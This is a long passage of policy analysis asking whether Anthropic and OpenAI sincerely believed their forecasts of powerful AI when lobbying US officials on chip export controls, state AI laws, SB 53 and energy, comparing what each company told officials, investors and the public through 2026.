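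The case for restricting chip sales to China depends heavily on when powerful AI is expected to arrive. Nvidia says that every chip it can't sell to China becomes business for Huawei, which will improve as it grows. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei answered this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He agreed that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. At least on chips, then, his request follows from his forecast, since someone who expected powerful AI in 2045 could accept everything he said about Huawei and still side with Nvidia.

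### Why Amodei wanted a lead although he feared a race

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, asked Amodei how he came to support export controls after warning for years about an AI race. Amodei answered that the danger was greatest if the United States and China were level, because each would then have strong economic and military reasons to keep going and neither could risk stopping to make its systems safe. Opponents of American safety laws argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct."

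Amodei's solution was for the United States to build a lead large enough that it could give up part of it for safety. If it were two years ahead, it could use six months to make its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. It could build that lead by moving faster, but that would use up the time it wanted for caution. Export controls would instead widen the gap by slowing China. He admitted that the plan "may be futile."

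This argument requires only a temporary lead, while the one in the essay he had just published relied on a lasting lead. In the interview he said that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible, and that the United States should use the time while it was ahead to negotiate some form of international governance. He did not explain how this fitted with the essay's suggestion that a temporary lead might become durable.

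Export controls would not make any company use its lead to work on safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use the extra two years to race each other. Amodei replied that a law can bind every American company, but nobody can bind both the US and Chinese governments. He was willing to try diplomacy, but thought a treaty might realistically make things 10 percent safer. His plan therefore needs both export controls on chips and binding rules for American companies. A company that only wanted favors would have good reason to ask for the chip controls, which hurt its Chinese competitors, but little reason to annoy the White House by asking for the rules.

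Amodei also made concessions that a lobbyist would probably have avoided. He said the case that AI endangers civilization was nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers pause, and that people who wanted a pause should first find better evidence. He called the openness of DeepSeek's model mostly a "red herring," passing up an easy chance to attack developers of open models, whom critics later accused him of trying to regulate out of existence. But he said he would not want a very powerful model released where China could get it. According to Quartz (2026), he acknowledged in July 2026 that banning open models would protect American companies from competition, denied that this had ever been his goal, and asked for tighter chip controls instead.

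Amodei told Schneider that he had long wanted the United States to stay ahead and was only now talking about it. Outsiders can't check what he privately believed, but part of this view was already public. He pointed out that his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, had called for democracies to secure the chip supply chain. The essay came out before Trump won the election and before R1 existed.

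### The moratorium on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress amended Trump's main tax and spending bill to include a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing rules aimed specifically at AI. The White House supported it, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow the industry. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it and that officials had come to see the company as an obstacle. His sources were anonymous and Anthropic declined to comment, but Amodei made his opposition public six days later in the New York Times.

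Amodei's objection to the moratorium rested on his forecast. Quartz quoted him as saying that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." Someone who expects the AI of 2035 to resemble that of 2025 can accept a ten-year ban, but for someone who expects powerful AI in 2027, the ban would stop the states from acting during the whole period that matters. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* includes his remark that the motives for the moratorium were understandable. He preferred a national transparency standard, and he objected that Congress was blocking state laws without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

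Critics thought the company was protecting its position in the market. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, warns that this kind of regulation keeps new companies out and protects the profits of existing ones. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, supported a national transparency rule but thought fifty state versions would be a burden and might even make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said the leading state proposals went far beyond transparency, with audits, mandatory assessments and in some cases criminal penalties.

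Mittelsteadt and Chilson have a good case against Amodei's policy, since the states might not have written the light rules he wanted. Protection from competitors is a less convincing explanation of his motive, because Anthropic would also have had to obey the fifty sets of rules. If such rules mainly protected rich incumbents, the richest should have welcomed them, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* quotes a Microsoft vice president warning against fifty conflicting approaches. Microsoft could pay for compliance far more easily than Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion.

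Albergotti suggested that Anthropic might benefit in subtler ways, by attracting researchers who see it as more principled and by being better placed under the next president. Both are plausible, and Anthropic has a strong interest in researchers' good opinion because it competes for a small number of them. But neither benefit supports the charge that Anthropic made its forecasts to win favors from the government in office, and a reputation for principle would attract these researchers only if many of them shared Anthropic's worries.

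Meanwhile, opposing the moratorium hurt Anthropic immediately. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) lists government contracts and influence over policy among the things an AI company could lose by falling out with the administration. Anthropic took other positions that irritated officials. According to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, it refused to let contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service use Claude for domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Those disputes had separate causes, so they don't show how much opposing the moratorium hurt Anthropic, but they make it hard to argue that the company put official favor first.

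### SB 53

After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on September 8, 2025. It would have preferred a federal law but again cited timing, writing that advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

Under the bill, large developers would have to publish their safety protocols, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They would face fines for breaking their published commitments. The bill also required confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally. This requirement matters for automated AI research because a company would be using its models internally to help design their successors, perhaps long before selling them.

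The critics' best evidence comes from Anthropic, which wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. The company therefore had little to lose by supporting the bill. According to the California State Senate, the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, also said it would put existing voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field.

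Anthropic had been much less enthusiastic about SB 1047, the stricter bill of the year before, which would have imposed more detailed duties. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Amodei as having had "mixed feelings" about it. He thought that precise testing rules would soon be out of date in such a fast-moving field. That is a reasonable objection, especially from someone who expects rapid progress, but a company that wanted to avoid the expense would also make it.

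Anthropic also argued for SB 53 on the grounds that developers under pressure to compete might cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A law would stop a less careful rival from gaining an advantage by doing so. A company has this commercial interest only if it intends to keep its own program, since one that planned to abandon its safety work when it became expensive would be better off without the law.

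Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained. It wanted developers to describe their tests in more detail and regulators to be able to update the rules. It warned that the bill's threshold, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, might miss some powerful ones. These were suggestions for later, and Anthropic risked nothing by making them. The endorsement is weaker evidence of sincerity than the opposition to the moratorium. It hurt Anthropic mainly politically, because David Sacks soon cited the company's support for state regulation as proof of regulatory capture.

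### Chip controls against Nvidia and the White House

Anthropic publicly defended Biden's diffusion rule before the administration had decided what to do about it. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on April 30, two weeks before companies had to comply, warned that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the deadline. Anthropic estimated that by 2027 countries using older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. It asked for stricter limits on small orders, but also wanted to let middle-tier countries with secure data centers buy more chips if their governments signed agreements to prevent smuggling.

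Anthropic also wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and among live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Nvidia dismissed these claims as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any single company's interest.

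The White House instead agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official who advises Anthropic, opposed the deal. Jack Clark was more diplomatic. He said that if the leaders of the AI companies were right about what was coming, data centers abroad would be like factories that could make both cars and tanks, and the United States would have to look closely at their security.

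The administration then let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, contrary to Anthropic's request in March. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described Amodei meeting officials that December to mend relations. Anthropic's spokesperson stressed their shared aim of America and its allies winning the AI race. Amodei still supported export controls. In January 2026, as Trump moved to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

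Commercial interest alone could explain Anthropic's support for chip export controls, but it explains the company's position on the moratorium less well. Controls make it harder for DeepSeek and other Chinese developers to compete with Claude, and they may leave more of Nvidia's chips for American buyers. Anthropic also had less to fear from angering Nvidia than many AI companies did, since Amazon is one of its backers and Amodei told Schneider that Anthropic also used Amazon's and Google's chips.

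Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had the same Chinese rivals as Anthropic, but all three wanted a looser diffusion rule. This is only limited evidence that Anthropic was moved by more than competition, because Google and Microsoft rent computing power to customers around the world and would lose business under the rule, while Anthropic had no such business to protect.

The revenue Anthropic put at risk is more informative. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) put the revenue affected by its decision to stop serving Chinese-owned companies at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $200 million a year would have been almost 3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the $7 billion rate it reported that October, and some 70 times its lobbying budget. The estimate is rough because it comes from Amodei and has no stated period. The ban also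 helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to train on Claude's outputs. Still, if Anthropic had only wanted to look tough on China, it could have praised export controls and kept the customers.

### Forecasters who had nothing to ask for

Some people with no request before the government agreed with Anthropic's forecast, which suggests that the company did not invent it for lobbying. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others described how AI might advance from agents that carry out simple tasks to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They were not asking for cheaper power or federal contracts, though Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI.

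A more useful check comes from a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, who took the forecast seriously but disagreed with it. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. He still thought that AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years, and that society was badly underprepared.

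He also argued that a system as capable as the one Anthropic defined would be able to do all or nearly all AI research without human help, an implication Anthropic had left out of its filing. He estimated that for the forecast to come true, AI would have to automate the engineering side of AI research by about December 2026 and the rest by about February 2027.

His main reason for doubt was a trend measured by METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would need. He expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks of about 16 hours half the time, which is far from replacing a research team. Progress has been faster. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put it at 16 hours or more, though it warned that its tasks can't measure such long times reliably. This weakens part of the case for 6 percent,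 but it doesn't address his other objection, that engineering inside a real company is harder than the self-contained tasks METR uses.

Academic support was vaguer. Anthropic cited the *International AI Safety Report*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, when it said it expected dramatic advances within two to four years, particularly in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The citation shows that scientists outside the industry took these risks seriously, but not that they shared Anthropic's timeline.

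Whether powerful AI is two years away or ten affects which requests an official should grant. An official who took the Redwood researcher's view would still want to test models and protect laboratories, since both take years to do well. But he would have no reason to add 50 gigawatts by 2027. He would also have to take Nvidia's warning about Huawei more seriously, because Amodei expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up in roughly a decade.

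None of this settles what the companies were thinking. Outside agreement makes it unlikely that they made up the idea that powerful AI would arrive soon, but they could have used the idea without believing it. Anthropic might have chosen the earliest date that serious people would defend because an early date made its requests urgent.

### Evidence that could settle it

The sincerity reading is worth something only if the record could count against it. The table gives five things to look for.

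| A company that meant its forecast would | It would count against the company if it |
|---|---|
| Give officials, investors and the public the same date with the same confidence | Gave an earlier or more certain date to whoever could grant it something |
| Change its requests when its forecast changed | Moved the date back by years and kept every request |
| Measure AI's effect on its own work, and pay for preparations that slow progress would make unnecessary | Planned its own business as though little would change |
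| Accept lost revenue or official anger | Dropped each position as soon as it became expensive |
| Say openly when a forecast had failed | Redefined the forecast or stayed silent |

A change in a company's policy position is evidence that it meant its forecast only if the forecast caused the change. In June 2026 Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that OpenAI, which had asked for federal preemption in 2025, was now urging Congress to build on existing state laws. Someone familiar with the industry's thinking said this was because states were moving ahead and Trump's executive order had not achieved what many companies hoped. That is a change of tactics, and it is not evidence of whether OpenAI had changed its mind about AGI.

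Anthropic's preparations slightly support the view that it meant its forecasts. Its 2023 safety policy, written well before it asked the White House to help secure laboratories, required stronger security as its models became more capable. Amodei told Schneider that the next level was meant to stop theft by capable criminals, and the highest levels theft by foreign governments. A company that expected AI to stay ordinary would have little reason to plan for the highest levels. But Anthropic was still at a level he called "relatively ordinary" for a technology company, so most of the expense lay ahead.

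Anthropic has done worst on correcting its forecasts. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Seven months later he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at the company, Amodei said it was true on many teams. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the same researcher estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to its shared programs, and 90 percent on only a minority of teams. He relied partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't check his figure either.

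The forecast then began to look late rather than wrong. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026), though he did not say how he had counted. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a Daring Fireball post written a year after the forecast by a blogger who had expected to laugh at it, concludes that Amodei was not exactly right but had mostly been too glib. The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to progress toward automated research. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees had reported that Claude made them only 20 to 40 percent faster.

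A company can sincerely make a forecast that comes true several months late. Claiming that the forecast has come true before it has is harder to excuse, and this error made Anthropic's technology look better than it was. The Redwood researcher concluded that outsiders should put little trust in Amodei's casual remarks, but he still trusted specific claims in Anthropic's technical reports, where more people check the wording.

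The researcher proposed that everyone treat the bigger forecast, that of powerful AI, as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI plainly could not automate AI research or most other work people do on a computer. Even a company that honestly gave a 50 percent chance would be wrong half the time, so a miss alone would not show bad faith. He was more worried that Anthropic would refuse to admit the miss, or admit it only long after the evidence was clear.

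## What companies told officials, investors and the public

The audience reading is that AI companies chose their words in 2025 to suit an administration that had already announced its preferences. This could be true even if a company stood to profit or believed its forecast, because it could still choose which parts of the forecast to tell each listener. Evidence against this reading would be a company describing the technology the same way to everyone, including the parts a particular listener would rather not hear.

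### "Safety," "dominance" and "race"

Casey Newton of Platformer wrote that officials had made clear, before the filings arrived, that they would accept ideas that sped up AI and helped America beat China, and that anything that got in the way was "off the table." He took the near absence of the word "safety" from the filings of OpenAI, Google and Meta as a sign that the companies had listened. In Anthropic's filing he found the word only in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic still addressed the subject, telling officials what its tests had found about biological weapons.

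Counting words is a crude test, and a later OpenAI document does not fit the pattern. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI to the same White House office that October, used "safety" at least ten times, even though the Commerce Department had dropped the word in June when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lehane used it mostly while asking for fewer rules. He asked that companies be allowed to do safety work on weapons-related topics without export licenses, and that they have legal immunity when they tested their models for dangers to children. He also repeated OpenAI's request for preemption as a reward for companies that work with the center.

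The word "dominance" clearly came from the government. OpenAI opened its March filing with the policy sentence from Trump's order, but dropped a word, so that "global AI dominance" became "global dominance." Anthropic's first sentence supported the effort to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership" in AI, whereas Amodei had written of democracies as a group in an essay the previous October. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, also pointed out that Anthropic's energy request fit Trump's slogan "build, baby, build," and that its plan to put AI into federal agencies fit Elon Musk's campaign to modernize them.

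OpenAI called AI "a race America can and must win" ten days before Trump signed his order, which does not mention China, so the companies did not take the idea of a race from the order. Democrats talked the same way. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warning that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere." Senators titled the May 2025 committee hearing where Altman testified "Winning the AI Race." Talk of a race would have pleased either party, so it shows the companies adapting to Washington more than to Trump.

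### Scholars on the language of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes governments feel insecure and less willing to talk to each other. They warned that a real race would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and would raise the risk of conflict. Winning would also be dangerous, since one group would then hold a great deal of power. They suggested describing AI as a project whose benefits countries could share.

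Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), after the race had come to mean a US-Chinese contest to build superintelligence. He argued that the evidence did not show that China's leaders were in such a contest, and that American talk of one could help start it.

OpenAI's March filing illustrates his concern, because it mentioned the approach of AGI and China's ambition for 2030 in the same sentence. China's 2017 national AI plan aims to make the country a world leader in AI research, industry and everyday use by 2030, but it does not commit China to building AGI. An official who read OpenAI's sentence quickly could easily conclude that the plan does.

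People who think the race is real can accept much of this. Chinese companies are training models months behind the American ones, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's aim is AGI. The Chinese armed forces could use a strong model whether or not the state had planned for it. Anthropic's leaders mostly argue from what China could do with enough chips, which doesn't depend on Beijing having decided anything yet. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether to act on a rival's abilities or its intentions. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is harder to dismiss, because a government that acts on abilities alone gives its rival a reason to do the same.

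None of this work tests whether the companies believed what they wrote. Comparing what each company told different audiences within a few months gives better evidence of that.

### Altman's essays and his Senate testimony

In *Reflections*, posted on his personal blog on January 5, 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to turn from AGI to superintelligence, with which "we can do anything else." He gave no date. He published *Three Observations* on February 9, and five weeks later OpenAI drew on that essay for much of its argument to the White House.

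The small changes between Altman's February text and OpenAI's March filing suggest the company thought officials needed to hear that AI progress would continue. In February, Altman was reassuring people who might pay for AI that the spending could continue. He wrote that a developer could apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains. His third observation was that the value of intelligence rises so steeply that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future." The filing moved the claim about value into its first principle. Its new third principle was that the time needed to improve a model keeps falling, and it ended with almost the same phrase, seeing "no reason why those advancements will stop in the near future."

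OpenAI's filing also left out parts of Altman's essay. The essay loosely defined AGI as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields," but the filing doesn't define it. Altman had also warned that the balance of power between capital and labor could "easily get messed up" and might need early intervention, and he had floated the idea of giving everyone on Earth a budget of computing power. In the filing, the threats to people's freedom are instead autocratic governments and "layers of laws and bureaucracy."

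The definition appeared again in Altman's testimony to the Senate commerce committee on May 8. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was "confident" of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office. In a Bloomberg interview that January, he had said only that AGI would probably arrive in that period. He also reminded senators that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told them in 2016 that AGI was 10 to 100 years away.

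The forecast had become firmer but easier to meet. According to Time, OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." A system that works at human level "in many fields" could fall well short of that. Altman conceded that the term was weakly defined, and that vagueness meant his confident forecast committed him to little.

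Altman also told senators that AI agents would handle real-world tasks in 2025, that AI might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026, and that robots could take on routine physical work in 2027. He repeated the three principles from the March filing, including the claim that models take less and less time to improve. He did not explain why, and his written statement does not mention AI doing AI research.

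Thirty-three days later, Altman gave the public almost the same schedule in *The Gentle Singularity*: agents in 2025, systems with novel insights in 2026 and possibly robots in 2027. He added that the ability to use advanced AI for "faster AI research" might be the most important thing about it. If researchers could do ten years' work in a year, or in a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would be very different. He called the existing use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement."

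As Fortune (2025) pointed out, Altman was describing researchers who use AI, which he said plainly was different from a system that rewrites its own code. His testimony still left out this idea, which by his own account may be the most significant thing about the technology. Both texts carry his name, so different authorship can't explain the omission, although his policy staff probably had more say in the testimony. He could have changed his mind, but only within the five weeks between the two texts.

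His forecasts for science varied in the other direction, with the more optimistic one going to senators, who could help OpenAI build. He told them that in 2026 AI may unlock "a new wave of scientific breakthroughs" in climate, health and national security. Six months later, in November, OpenAI told the public that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. He had described the breakthroughs only as a possibility, however, and the company's outlook could have changed in those six months.

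Altman's position on regulation changed far more from one administration to the next than from one audience to another. In testimony in 2023, he proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models (Fortune, 2025). At a hearing in May 2025, he and three other executives urged a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025). The Biden administration was open to regulation in 2023 and the Trump administration was hostile to it in 2025, so the change is what we would expect if he tailored his position to his audience. But OpenAI was also a much larger company by 2025, with more to lose from a licensing agency, and self-interest alone could account for the change.

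### The October 2025 letter and the automated researcher

In his October 27, 2025 letter to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, Lehane asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, almost double what the United States added in 2024. China added far more that year, and he called the difference an "electron gap" that threatened the American lead in AI.

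He supported the target mostly with economic arguments. An internal OpenAI analysis found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic growth over three years. Another analysis, commissioned by OpenAI, estimated that the company's building plans for the next five years would need the equivalent of a fifth of the country's existing workers in trades such as electrical work. He asked for wider tax credits, grants and loans for manufacturers, faster permits, and a strategic reserve of copper and other raw materials. He also proposed a "Classified Stargate" of secure data centers for the government's own AI.

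Lehane mentioned AGI only when he stated OpenAI's mission. He predicted a loop in which more capacity to power AI would make energy generation more efficient, but he did not write that AI would help to build better AI. He also called states "laboratories for democracy," a phrase that was in OpenAI's January Blueprint but not in its March filing. He applied it to subjects such as child safety and job training, and still wanted states kept out of national security.

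The next day, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the company's research goals on a livestream. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the aim as AI that can handle entire research projects on its own. In a summary that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, Altman set targets of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI has since said it met the intern goal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

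Altman wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail" to meet its goals but that, given the potential impact, it was "in the public interest to be transparent about this." The day before, the company had sent the White House an 11-page letter about the future of American AI that did not mention the goals. They were unlikely to have been a last-minute idea, since The Information called an automated researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

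Asked when AGI would happen, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and instead gave the March 2028 date for the automated researcher, TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported. Less than six months earlier, he had given senators a date for AGI.

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving the goals out of a letter about energy. Even 900,000 chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, would draw less than 1.5 gigawatts, which does little to justify a request for 100 gigawatts a year. Jobs, factories and cheaper power are much better arguments for a request that size. But Lehane also argued that the US needed to stay ahead of China, and a research program meant to speed up AI itself would have been an obvious reason to care about that lead. On its livestream, by contrast, OpenAI presented the goals together with a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing, according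 to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

On November 6, 2025, ten days after asking the White House to help it build faster, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*, which described current systems as closer to "80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%." The company called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. It wrote that safety research could inform decisions such as whether "the whole field should slow development" as systems capable of recursive self-improvement came closer. It also wanted the leading laboratories to agree on ways to reduce the pressure to race each other.

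In its November post, OpenAI told the public far more about self-improving AI than it told the White House, but its requests changed little and its position on state law was the same. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, OpenAI said, most developers should face minimal new regulation and no "50-state patchwork." If superintelligence arrived quickly, it said, ordinary regulation probably would not work, and companies would need to cooperate closely with the executive branches of several governments. OpenAI asked for no binding rules on itself in either case.

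### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's earliest statements in this comparison were to potential investors, in a funding-round pitch deck that the news site TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any that existed at the time. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) repeated the deck's description of this model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching."

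That phrase sounds like recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor, but Slashdot traced it to constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic invented. In constitutional AI, a model learns by criticizing and revising its own answers according to a written list of principles, which reduces the need for people to rate them.

According to TechCrunch, Anthropic's deck also made a bolder claim, that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." This prediction of a lasting lead came almost two years before Amodei's essay on chip controls. The quoted passage does not give a reason for it. The reason could have been automated research, or that a company with the best model earns more money to spend on the next one.

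Anthropic wrote to investors in 2023 about which companies would win, but its 2025 filing was about the United States winning. Investors profit when a company leads, while a government wants its country to lead, so Anthropic emphasized the lead that mattered to each audience. Both predictions could come true if an American company stayed ahead. The investors' version would have been awkward in a filing, though, because an official might have wondered who would compete with the winner. The prediction in the investor deck also lends slight support to Gavin Baker's secondhand story about Amodei's ambitions, but the deck is old, and a young company raising billions has good reason to exaggerate.

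Anthropic's dates for powerful AI also varied by audience, and the firmest appeared in a public announcement rather than in a filing to officials. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its March 2025 filing, Anthropic told officials that it could emerge "as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. In the public announcement of that filing, Anthropic cited Amodei's essay but was firmer than either text, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." If Anthropic had been exaggerating mainly to win favors, it would have put its firmest date in the filing. More likely, someone shortened a qualified sentence for a web page, although the filing's unhedged line about "this Administration" shows that Anthropic could be careless with officials too.

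In January, before Anthropic filed its comment to the White House, Amodei wrote in a public essay that a temporary lead might become lasting because AI systems can help make smarter ones. He published it during an argument in Washington about chip exports, so he presumably expected officials to read it. Anthropic left the point out of its comment, but Clark gave a House committee test results on the subject in June.

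### The statements side by side

The table lists what each company told each audience about AI speeding up AI research.

| Date | Company | Audience | AI speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (press reports) | Anthropic | Investors | "Self-teaching" refers to a training method; leading companies will be impossible to catch, with no reason quoted |
| January 2025 | Anthropic | Public | AI that helps make smarter AI might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one |
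| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic | White House | Nothing |
| March 13, 2025 | OpenAI | White House | Models take less time to improve; no claim that AI is the cause |
| May 8, 2025 | OpenAI | Senate (written) | The same as in March |
| June 10, 2025 | OpenAI | Public | AI tools for AI research are a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" |
| June 25, 2025 | Anthropic | House | Test results on AI writing faster training code |
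| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI | White House | Nothing |
| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI | Public | Automated research intern by September 2026, full researcher by March 2028 |
| November 6, 2025 | OpenAI | Public | The field might need to slow down as recursive self-improvement approaches |

OpenAI discussed automated research in all three of its public statements from June onward and in none of the three it wrote for officials. If OpenAI had been making its most dramatic claims to win favors, it would have made this one to the White House, which it was asking for power lines, permits and money. That motive therefore explains its statements on automated research poorly. It explains its statements on AGI better, since OpenAI gave the senators a firm date tied to the sitting president's term.

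Writing to suit the audience would explain both. A government might want to be first to AGI, and tying it to Trump's term offers him the credit. Recursive self-improvement is harder to present as good news. In November, OpenAI itself linked it to catastrophic risk and a possible slowdown, and an official who took that seriously might ask why the company should be exempt from state safety laws. An administration that had complained about "hand-wringing" would not have welcomed the subject either.

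A critic could say that companies were still positioning themselves by leaving out what didn't help their case, even if they invented nothing that did. The public record isn't enough to distinguish that from ordinary tact. Finding out whether someone removed a passage on automated research, and why, would require drafts of the filings or accounts from people who worked on them. Policy staff answering an administration's questions about energy and permits may not have thought of the subject.

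OpenAI also discussed its goals openly. The press covered Altman's June essay and the livestream, and any official could have read about the goals within a day of receiving Lehane's letter. In March, OpenAI had given the White House a link to one of Altman's earlier essays. Officials who read only the company's submissions missed the emphasis in its public statements and the reasoning about how fast progress would lead to faster progress.

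The idea that companies adjusted their forecasts to suit their audience fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic left automated research out of one document for the White House, but three months later its head of policy, Jack Clark, discussed it with a House committee and said nobody would want an unreliable system to design its own successor. The committee studies competition with China, so a comparison with DeepSeek suited it, but that doesn't explain the warning about unreliable systems. Clark was asking the government for more testing, and the alarming part of the forecast supported that request, while OpenAI was asking for fewer rules and had less use for it.

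## What the government granted, and whether the forecasts helped

Whether officials granted a company's requests doesn't show whether they believed its forecast. But if companies made forecasts to win favors, those forecasts should have won some. By December 2026 the Trump administration had given AI companies most of what they wanted on building permits and on exports to friendly countries. Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, and the White House had publicly ruled out a bailout. The administration's policy on selling chips to China had changed direction several times.

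| Request | Who wanted it | What the government did | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, electric utilities | Action Plan and data center order, July 23, 2025 | Largely granted; AI companies have pledged to pay for their own power |
| A looser diffusion rule | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft (Anthropic wanted it tighter) | Commerce withdrew the rule, May 2025 | Granted, and more |
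| No H20 chips for China | Anthropic | License requirement, April 2025; reversal, July 2025; sales of the stronger H200 allowed, December 2025 | Refused; Nvidia has halted H200 shipments and Congress is considering a ban |
| Better enforcement of chip controls | Anthropic | Action Plan, July 2025; rule on overseas data centers, November 16, 2026 | Partly granted |
| Federal preemption of state AI law | OpenAI, Google, Uber, JPMorgan Chase | Senate removed a moratorium, July 1, 2025; executive order, December 11, 2025 | No federal law; the leading House bill may let stricter state laws stand |
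| Federal testing of AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute, June 2025; the plan gave it more work | Granted, but no federal law requires companies to take part |
| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing in the plan; Trump supported the companies in a speech, July 23, 2025 | Still a question for the courts |
| Government loans and guarantees | OpenAI | Data center order allowed aid to large projects, July 2025; David Sacks ruled out a bailout, November 2025 | OpenAI has said it does not want guarantees for its data centers |

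### What the Action Plan took from the filings

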